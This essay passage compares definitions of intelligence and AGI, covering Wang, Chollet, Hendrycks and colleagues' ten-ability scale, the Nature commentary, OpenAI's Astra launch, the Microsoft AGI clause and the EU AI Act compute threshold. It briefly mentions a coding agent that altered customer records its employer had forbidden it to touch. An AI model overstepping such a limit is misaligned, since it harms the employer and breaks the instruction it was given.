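Wang also judges adaptation by the system's past experience rather than by how things turn out. An agent may still have acted intelligently if it drops a detail it later needs, as long as nothing in its experience marked that detail as important. The coding agent described at the beginning doesn't have this excuse if it wrote its own summary, because its employer had told it never to alter the customer records. On Wang's view, deciding what to keep when memory runs out is a central use of intelligence, so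 an agent that does it badly is less intelligent. But if the harness used a fixed rule to shorten the history, the engineer made the bad decision.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with shortage is a key sign of intelligence, but they describe two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might leave out. A Resilient Expert has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Bees come close when they navigate, because they can use landmarks, the sun, the polarity of light and a record of their own movements. A Fragile Genius does something very impressive but copes badly with shortage, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. Crosby and Shevlin think most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since without modern technology and other people's knowledge we would struggle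 to find food or treat an injury.

Wang has a partial answer to both. His definition refers to a capacity, and a Resilient Expert could have the capacity to adapt without ever needing it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The composer also adapts with insufficient knowledge whenever he writes music, because nobody has a procedure for producing a great symphony. But this second answer implies that almost any difficult task involves insufficient knowledge, so the definition no longer separates people who cope well with shortage from people who are good at something hard. Crosby and Shevlin would give success at complex tasks a larger role, which seems right. Astra's score fell from nearly perfect to 62.7% when a harness discarded its reasoning, which makes it look somewhat like a Fragile Genius, but it would be perverse to conclude that it was not intelligent at those games.

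### Learning a lot from a little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) counts different limits, defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Chollet calls skill "merely the output" of intelligence because a developer with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can hardly generalise.

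This is a strong argument against inferring intelligence from a score alone. ARC-AGI-3 applies similar reasoning by using unfamiliar games and penalizing extra moves. Chollet's definition doesn't list computing time or memory among the resources it penalizes an agent for using, but he does say that it encompasses memory. This makes sense, because an agent that forgets what it has learned needs the same experience again. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning from past data, although it doesn't count the computing resources an agent uses.

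*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns and adapts quickly but makes reasoning errors that an adult would avoid. If only efficient learning counts, an experienced scientist who learns new things slowly could be less intelligent than her six-year-old, even though she can solve problems that the child can't understand. Chollet can reply that she has more skill and the child more intelligence, but many people would also count her ability to reason through a new problem as intelligence, and that ability took her decades to develop.

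### How limits shaped human intelligence

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces the features of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. He doesn't define intelligence in general.

People have to learn quickly because life is short and sometimes dangerous. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing them all. By contrast, the language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. Because each person has only one brain, people also break problems into parts. For example, the best solutions to a Rubik's cube never take more than 20 moves, but they have little structure and storing them takes a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, following methods that fit in a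 short booklet.

The limit on communication is the most extreme of the three. *Living Together* (2017) says people can communicate by talking or reading at about 60 bits per second at most, compared with gigabits per second for computers. Computers can send each other their data, but people can't copy what they have learned from one brain to another, so they need language, teaching and institutions that outlive them.

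Griffiths concludes that machines without these limits may lack the traits that the limits produced, but that they would still have a different "flavor" of intelligence. His argument therefore doesn't show that scarcity is part of intelligence, even if scarcity explains why people set subgoals. Similarly, a cook who grew up poor may have learned to make excellent meals from very little, but she doesn't become a worse cook when she can afford better ingredients.

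I also question his claim that subgoals are unnecessary with enough computation. It is true in principle, and Go programs do make moves that experts can't connect to any particular goal. But no available amount of computation will let an agent plan every step of a month's work in advance. Today's agents have far more data than a person and can copy their weights freely, but their context windows are finite. Griffiths's theory predicts that such agents will resemble people where they face the same limits and differ elsewhere. Astra's compact notes in the Standard harness fit this prediction well, since Astra lost whatever it didn't write down and had to choose what to keep.

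### Working memory and reasoning in people

Working memory is the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Pothos and Widdows (2025) report in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that some psychologists explain intelligence in terms of working memory because people who have more of it also tend to reason better. In 1990, Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between working memory and reasoning, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

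In 2005, Phillip Ackerman and two colleagues disputed how strongly working memory is linked to general intelligence. They pooled results from many studies and estimated the correlation at about 0.48. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, which on this estimate is less than a quarter. Michael Kane and colleagues replied that the estimate was too low. Any single test partly measures things specific to that test, so they looked at studies that used several tests of each ability and correlated what the working memory tests had in common with what the reasoning tests had in common. The typical correlation was 0.72, so working memory and reasoning share about half their variation. Both sides agreed that the two are not the same thing.

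Kane and colleagues' method is better suited to comparing underlying abilities, so the link is probably strong. But even a perfect correlation would not show that working memory is part of intelligence. The lengths of people's left and right legs are almost perfectly correlated, and neither leg is part of the other. Working memory and reasoning might correlate strongly because both depend on something else, such as control of attention. Or they might do so because reasoning tests require people to remember intermediate results, in which case a poor memory would hide good reasoning, as an auxiliary factor does.

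To separate them, a psychologist could apply Miller and Chomsky's test and let people write down every intermediate step. If those with poor working memory still did worse, something other than memory would have to explain the difference, perhaps how they chose what to write. A small memory may also sometimes be an advantage. Pothos and Widdows mention Elissa Newport's argument that limits on working memory help people learn in complex domains. If so, a larger memory might change how a person learns instead of only removing an obstacle.

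A weak correlation would not settle the matter either. Intelligence tests measure differences between people, and a feature everyone shares can't explain those differences, however essential it is to intelligence. Wang argues that psychologists rarely mention insufficient knowledge and resources when they define intelligence because everybody they study works under these limits.

### The man who could not remember the test

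People can score well on intelligence tests even when their long-term memory is severely impaired. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from the brain of Henry Molaison, known for decades only as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. From then on he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Yet he scored 112 on an intelligence test in 1955, compared with 104 before the operation, where 100 is average. He could still repeat a short list of digits, use the vocabulary he had learned before the surgery and hold a conversation, though he forgot it soon afterwards.

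His scores are good evidence that people can solve the problems in an intelligence test without being able to form lasting new memories. They aren't evidence that people can do so without working memory, because his was largely intact. His scores also depended on what the tests measured. Legg and Hutter point out that standard intelligence tests are static, meaning that they present one-off problems and don't directly measure how a person learns over time. In a dynamic test, the tester gives feedback after each problem and the person has to use it on the next. H.M. would have done badly on any dynamic test that required him to remember facts from an hour before, though he could learn some physical skills and got better at tracing a star in a mirror without remembering that he had practised.

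H.M.'s rating under these theories would therefore differ from his test result. On Legg and Hutter's measure, he would score lower in every environment where success depends on events he had forgotten. By Chollet's, he had lost much of his ability to turn experience into skill. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI scores memory separately, so the loss would appear in that score. Most people who hear about H.M. say that he lost his memory, not his intelligence. This description favours those who would excuse an AI system's forgetting, but it fits a man whose reasoning people could observe over a few minutes better than it fits a claim about doing the full range of human mental work. H.M. could not have held a job that required him to remember an instruction from the morning. Nearly everyone can remember such an instruction, but an AI system may not be able to.

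## What do the AGI definitions now in use count?

An AI system that, like the amnesic patient H.M., reasoned well but formed no lasting memories would count as AGI under some current definitions but not others. The definitions differ on what a system must show and under what conditions, and most leave the conditions to whoever runs the test.

The term AGI is older than this dispute. Huxiu traces it to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in a little-noticed 1997 article, and to Shane Legg, who proposed it again a few years later as a book title. By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters AI, and Legg's circle wanted a name for the field's original goal of building a machine with the whole of human intelligence.

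### Potential rather than deployment

Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google. In 2023 he and other researchers there, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, published *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system on how well it does tasks and how wide a range it can do. A Competent AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. An Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso AGI the 99th.

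One of the paper's principles is to judge capabilities rather than processes, so a system doesn't have to think as people do. Another is to judge potential rather than deployment. A system that can do the work qualifies even if nobody uses it, since laws, cost or public opposition may prevent its deployment.

This makes AGI a matter of competence, though a system still has to demonstrate it on actual tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that the image generator DALL-E 2 might be Expert in theory but only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. A clumsy prompt hides what a system can do, and few people would lower the system's rating because of one. A short context window is a harder case, because people may disagree about whether it is an external obstacle or part of the system. Under the principle, external obstacles don't count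 against a system, but the principle doesn't help settle that disagreement.

Huxiu describes DeepMind's current approach as a cognitive profile, which measures each faculty separately. The advantage is that excellent mathematics can't make up for a poor memory. But anyone who measures memory still has to decide whether the system may use notes stored by its harness.

### Work that people pay for

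OpenAI's charter, as an October 2026 EconoTimes report quotes it, reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by performance. An employer doesn't care whether an agent keeps an instruction in its weights, its context window or a file, so the harness and its tools count as part of the system. The system must also be highly autonomous. People may build the harness in advance, as they build software for human employees, but an agent isn't doing the job on its own if someone has to step in every afternoon to restore a lost warning.

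Nobody has measured "most economically valuable work" directly. The closest measure is probably GDPval, an evaluation with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced Astra. OpenAI did report scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 18.1%. It listed no human scores for comparison, so we can't tell from these results whether Astra outperforms people.

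Scores on separate tasks may also miss what goes wrong when a system runs something for months. Huxiu mentions a San Francisco shop that an AI system managed on its own. The shop fell behind on its rent, the system approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the business lost $62,000 in its first four months. Perhaps the system could have handled each decision well if someone had reminded it of the accounts, but that would not excuse its performance under the charter's standard.

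### Learning as efficiently as a person

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This is a competence at learning, and a list of skills a system already has can't establish it.

ARC-AGI-3 is one attempt to measure general intelligence, and Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on the harness. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When the test came out, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

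Whether Astra learns "as efficiently" as a person depends on how efficiency is measured. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in moves even after AI systems could finish the games. But human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, while Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, which is some 27 times as much. Most of the testers' fee paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Chollet's theory is about learning from little experience, so moves are the right measure for this definition, but a reader who took "efficiently" in its everyday sense could conclude that people are more efficient.

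The definition also covers far more than the test. People usually solve one of these games in minutes, but learning to be a nurse or a carpenter takes years, and each month's learning builds on the last. Huxiu notes that the notation Astra invents for a game doesn't carry over to other tasks. A person who devised a good notation would normally still remember it the next day. So the definition's "any skill a human can" seems to require lasting memory, which a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't demonstrate.

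### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, test for lasting memory directly. By their definition, an AGI is at least the equal of a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", that is, in how many kinds of mental task it can do and how well it does them. To decide what that includes, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century by finding out which test results tend to go together. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it and give each a weight of 10%:

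| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to understanding long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
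| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Some of these points depend on resource limits. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of the points GPT-4 lost in reading and writing to its small context window, which kept it from reading long documents. GPT-5 earned those points. They therefore count the length of the window as part of the ability to read, whereas Miller and Chomsky would have looked for the same ability when more memory was available.

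The reasoning points GPT-5 lost were on induction and a card-sorting test, in which the player must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Astra did something much like this in ARC-AGI-3, so a newer model would probably do better there.

Both models scored zero for storing new memories. In the sample questions, the system must recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, name a person it met yesterday, or format a balance sheet by the standard it discussed with the user that week. One item on the list is applying a user's rules and corrections consistently over time without a reminder, which the coding agent that altered the customer records failed to do.

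Equal weights give breadth priority, but they have strange consequences. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, and the speed tests include drawing circles with a mouse. A deaf professor would lose most of the marks for auditory processing and could hardly score much above 90%, though nobody would doubt her general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also explain that 100% represents mastery of everything in the tests, not a typical graduate's score. Most people would therefore fall short of 100%, which makes it a poor threshold for general intelligence.

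Adding up the scores causes another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but in a sum, strong parts make up for weak ones. A system could score 90% with no ability to store memories, though they acknowledge that "amnesia" would severely limit it. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would overcorrect by giving both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, hiding everything that improved between them. They recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total, which seems the best solution.

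### When a workaround hides a weakness

OpenAI argued that the ARC-AGI-3 harness hid a strength. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about hidden weaknesses. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another, and so looks more general than it is.

The main example Hendrycks and colleagues give is the long context window. Developers put a whole body of code or weeks of messages into the window because the model can't learn them in any lasting way. In the paper's terms, working memory substitutes for long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this expensive and inefficient, and say that so much text can overload the model's attention and that the method fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer a system that keeps adjusting its weights as it gains experience, for example through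 a small add-on set of weights.

Their other example is search, which means a model makes things up less often but conceals two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update.

In the terms philosophers use for dispositions, OpenAI was describing a mask, which hides an ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues are describing a mimic, which produces the right behaviour without the ability. Both descriptions could be true of Astra. Retaining its reasoning revealed its ability to work out the rules of a game, but the same setting may also mimic a memory that Astra doesn't have.

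If the charge of contortion is right, the workaround should fail when the task outgrows it. The evidence since 2025 is mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for Sol, on a test of retrieving the right item from among eight similar ones in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. This weakens the claim that long contexts overload attention. In Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows, so it can recover a requirement that its notes left out. These features may keep a project going for weeks, but they let Astra get better at a kind of work only by rereading, not in the way an employee does.

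People rely on contortions too. One of the sample questions for long-term memory is "Can you remind me what our grocery list is?", and most households answer it by reading the list on the fridge. We accept this because they could remember the list if they had to. An agent with a good file of notes could also answer most of the sample questions correctly, so a tester can't tell from the answers alone whether it is using memory or a substitute. The tester has to decide whether to allow notes, and up to ten points of the total depend on that decision.

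### The case that general intelligence is already here

In a commentary in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and take this to mean breadth across many domains and real strength within them. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they then reject four demands that critics often make of such a system: that it be perfect, master every task, work as a human mind does, and surpass people. They reject the first two because no individual person meets them, and the last because nobody thinks it is necessary in a human.

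They describe three tiers of evidence. The first is roughly the Turing test, which a machine passes if people in a typed conversation take it for a person. Other researchers at San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the actual human. The second tier includes achieving gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The commentary argues that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

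This claim is about competence, but the evidence for it is performance. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the commentary's defence of inferring one from the other: with other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We watch what they do, and the evidence accumulates.

Several of the commentary's replies to objections contradict the other definitions. Critics say that language models need far more data than children do. The commentary answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. If that is right, learning efficiency is not part of intelligence, and ARC Prize's definition measures the wrong thing. The reply is sound for a skill that someone already has but weaker for a new one, because we would expect the faster learner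 to be ahead for years if both masters took up an unfamiliar game. The commentary also treats speed and profitability as possible results of general intelligence rather than part of its definition, which removes the basis for the definition in OpenAI's charter.

It answers other objections by comparing models with people and imagined minds. It argues that intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence and we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. It argues that intelligence doesn't require setting one's own goals either, since we would call the Oracle of Delphi intelligent if we imagined it as something that answers correctly whenever anyone asks. It also argues that making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories.

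Readers of Daily Nous criticised these replies. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Will Conner argued that a generally intelligent system may need to form and pursue new goals in new situations, and that the Oracle doesn't show otherwise. Conner has a point, because although the Oracle shows that something can be intelligent without initiative, "almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do" surely includes running a project or a shop, which an oracle that only answers questions can't do. Another reader, posting as nikolasdi, responded to the comparison with false memories that a professor can usually tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, while a model's errors are hard to predict.

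The philosopher Tim Maudlin challenged the inference from behaviour to intelligence. He repeated Block's point that a look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. When we infer intelligence from another person's behaviour, Maudlin argued, we also rely on knowing that they are a person. He compared this to judging at a glance that the fruit in a shop is real, which is enough until you learn that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

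This is a good reason to discount tests that resemble a model's training data, but not everything. The ARC-AGI-3 games were unfamiliar, and Astra's results on them came seven months after the commentary, so the commentary's case is now stronger than when it was published.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks we should say only that a model behaves *as if* it knew the law, because its makers designed it to produce the signs by which we recognise thought. He considers it circular to judge a system by the same signs used to build it. Yet he grants that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine behaving as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Much of the work that AGI definitions mention is like code in this respect. His distinction matters more where a model's words are supposed to express something, as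 when a lonely person asks for comfort.

Two further comments concern limits on time and memory. Kenny Easwaran pointed out that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine but usually takes much longer, so if intelligence includes acting in good time, the imitation could be much less intelligent than the original. David Duffy compared models that can't recall earlier conversations to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and said that such a deficit doesn't stop someone from being generally intelligent. People ordinarily say the same of H.M., and Hendrycks and colleagues could agree while still denying that he matches a well-educated adult in every ability.

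The disagreement is partly about terminology. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the commentary for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. Many people use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a machine that can take over most human mental work. A person with severe amnesia could not do that, but still has general intelligence.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

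OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing, where the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was more definite in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), which was recorded before the launch and published the day after: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

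Within days, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. This was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He had cited the popularity of AI agents the first time.

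Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Both men had something to sell, though that doesn't make them wrong. A more serious problem is that their statements are hard to check. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, tests of whether a machine could hold a human job or make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

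The society concluded that Astra's results cover several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For the imitation game, the society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Days after the two statements, OpenAI released a proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

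Marcus, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but denied that success on ARC-AGI-3 proves AGI. He thought the key question was how robustly Astra can model new situations, and he expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Huxiu goes further and treats the disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, since the arguing would have stopped if it had. That doesn't follow, because people can agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about whether a term applies, as astronomers did when they argued over whether Pluto was a planet.

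Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra did far better than Sol, even with the Standard harness. Someone who thinks Astra is AGI and Sol is not must have a definition closer to ARC Prize's than to one based on average results over many tests.

The verdict on Astra changes with the definition, and often again with what one takes the definition to be about:

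| Definition | If competence counts | If performance counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Very strong in mathematics and coding; no rating across most cognitive tasks | Lower wherever a prompt or harness brings out less than its best |
| OpenAI's charter | Open, since it might outperform people at work that nobody has tried it on | Not shown: no GDPval score, and 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| ARC Prize | 99.9% on the games when it keeps its reasoning; "any skill" remains untested | 62.7% on the games with the Standard harness |
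| Hendrycks and colleagues | At most 90% if its weights don't change in use, because notes are a contortion | Up to ten points more if answers from notes earn the marks for memory |
| The *Nature* commentary | Yes, because earlier models already qualified | Yes, because lapses don't disqualify people either |

A judgement of competence excuses failures, but it can still be harsher than a judgement of performance. It is more generous to Astra under ARC Prize's definition, because suitable test conditions restore the reasoning that a harness had deleted. It is harsher under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because suitable conditions for testing memory require Astra to work without its notes.

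## Should a law or contract turn on shown performance or on underlying capacity?

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman left users to decide whether it qualified as AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). People can disagree about this without settling the question, but the parties to a contract have to settle it if money depends on the answer. A trigger is a condition in a contract or law that changes somebody's rights or duties once it is met.

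Insurers have long experience with choosing what triggers a payment. An ordinary storm policy pays for damage, so an assessor has to visit the house, estimate the loss and perhaps argue with the owner about whether the roof was already rotten. Other policies pay a fixed sum when the wind at a named weather station passes, say, 120 miles per hour. These pay quickly and leave little to argue about, but they may pay an owner whose house is undamaged and pay nothing to one who lost her roof in a gust the station didn't record.

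A workable trigger in a law or contract needs a fact that someone can establish, a date when it became true, a party with the authority to decide, and some protection against people who would profit from rigging the result. Wind speed meets all four requirements well, but OpenAI and Microsoft found over nearly seven years that general intelligence meets them poorly.

### The AGI clause

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's description of its own structure, which let its board decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover a system that qualified. Huxiu says the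 clause was meant to protect OpenAI's mission, because the founders thought AGI would be too important to belong to one company.

techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes a definition of AGI from the 2019 agreement, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. This contradicts Huxiu's further claim that the contract never defined AGI. The quoted definition closely follows the charter's, describing a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". It did not specify how to establish that a system had reached AGI, and the agreement left that decision to the board of one of the two parties.

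Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a later agreement, made in 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Accountants can verify actual profits, but the quoted wording refers to the *ability* to generate them. If only actual profits counted, the trigger was years away, because OpenAI was losing money and, as The Decoder reported, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If ability was enough, OpenAI could have declared AGI as soon as it had a system that would earn $100 billion under suitable conditions, and checking this would have required forecasts of prices and competition. Profit is also poor evidence of intelligence. An unremarkable product can make a fortune by being popular, and a competitor that gives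 away something similar can leave a brilliant system earning nothing.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts at roughly 20%. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI.

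The panel was a clear improvement, because OpenAI could no longer free itself from the payments just by making an announcement. Yet Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not describe either one.

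The 2025 agreement relied on a panel's expert judgement for declaring AGI, but another provision used a measurable quantity to limit its development. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, though if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, or limits on the amount of computing. The companies described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

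In April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the clause was gone, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything. Dates work well as triggers because they are easy to verify and neither company can bring them forward. But they don't serve the clause's original purpose, since Microsoft's licence will still cover AGI if OpenAI builds it in 2028.

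### What could the panel have decided about Astra?

Suppose the 2025 terms had still been in force in September 2026 and OpenAI had declared Astra to be AGI. The company's own leaders disagreed about whether it was. Huxiu relays that, within ten days, Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, its chief research officer put it 80% of the way there, and Brockman thought it had arrived.

Suppose also that the panel had tested Astra on a large sample of paid work and found a gap like the one on ARC-AGI-3. Astra outperformed people at 40% of the work with a harness that discarded its reasoning, and at 75% with one that kept it. "Most" presumably means more than half, so the choice of harness would have decided the case.

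The wording favours the higher figure. The definition refers to a system rather than a model, and a harness is part of a system. The reported 2023 terms concerned what OpenAI had developed, and OpenAI had developed both retained reasoning and compaction. A result achieved with PRO-LONG, Duke University's logging harness, would have been harder to credit to OpenAI under those terms.

Microsoft could still have objected that "outperforms" should take account of cost, since Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 27 times as much per game as the human testers. It could also have asked how often Astra must succeed at a job to count as outperforming people. The published definition doesn't address either point. The panel would have had to make up the missing terms of the contract, and whichever company lost could reasonably have complained.

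The delay would have been expensive too. If OpenAI took in, say, $3 billion a month, Microsoft's 20% share would have been worth $600 million for each month of argument. OpenAI would also have chosen when to make the declaration and which evidence to present.

A panel that judged competence would have had less trouble with the two harnesses, because the lower score would have mattered little once Astra had succeeded with its own earlier conclusions restored. But the panel would have had to infer from the tasks it had tested how Astra would do at work nobody had tried it on, and honest experts could easily have disagreed about that.

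### Counting operations instead of testing behaviour

The European Union's AI Act also has a trigger based on capability, but its drafters added a number to support it. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* defines partly as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Providers of models classed as posing systemic risk have extra duties, such as testing the models for dangers and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

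"Capabilities" suggests competence, but "recorded" suggests measured results. A rival model that scored 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would exceed Astra's recorded result in one harness and fall well short of it in the other. The definition also depends on the competition, so a model that matched the best in 2024 may be far behind them in 2026 without having lost any ability.

Article 51 offers a way around these problems. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

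There are two main ways to estimate the total number of operations used in training. The first multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. The second multiplies the hardware's actual speed by its running time. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they pass 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A report in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* examines both methods and the difficulty of verifying what companies declare. It discusses checks such as comparing the two estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

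As a trigger, the training-compute total is much closer to the weather station than to the AGI clause. Nobody has to test the model's behaviour, and the total is the same whichever harness people later use. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that companies also know the total early, because they have to plan large training runs and reserve the computing in advance. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will.

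*Recital 111* calls the amount of training computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. Another part of the recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks. Article 51 authorizes the Commission to do both.

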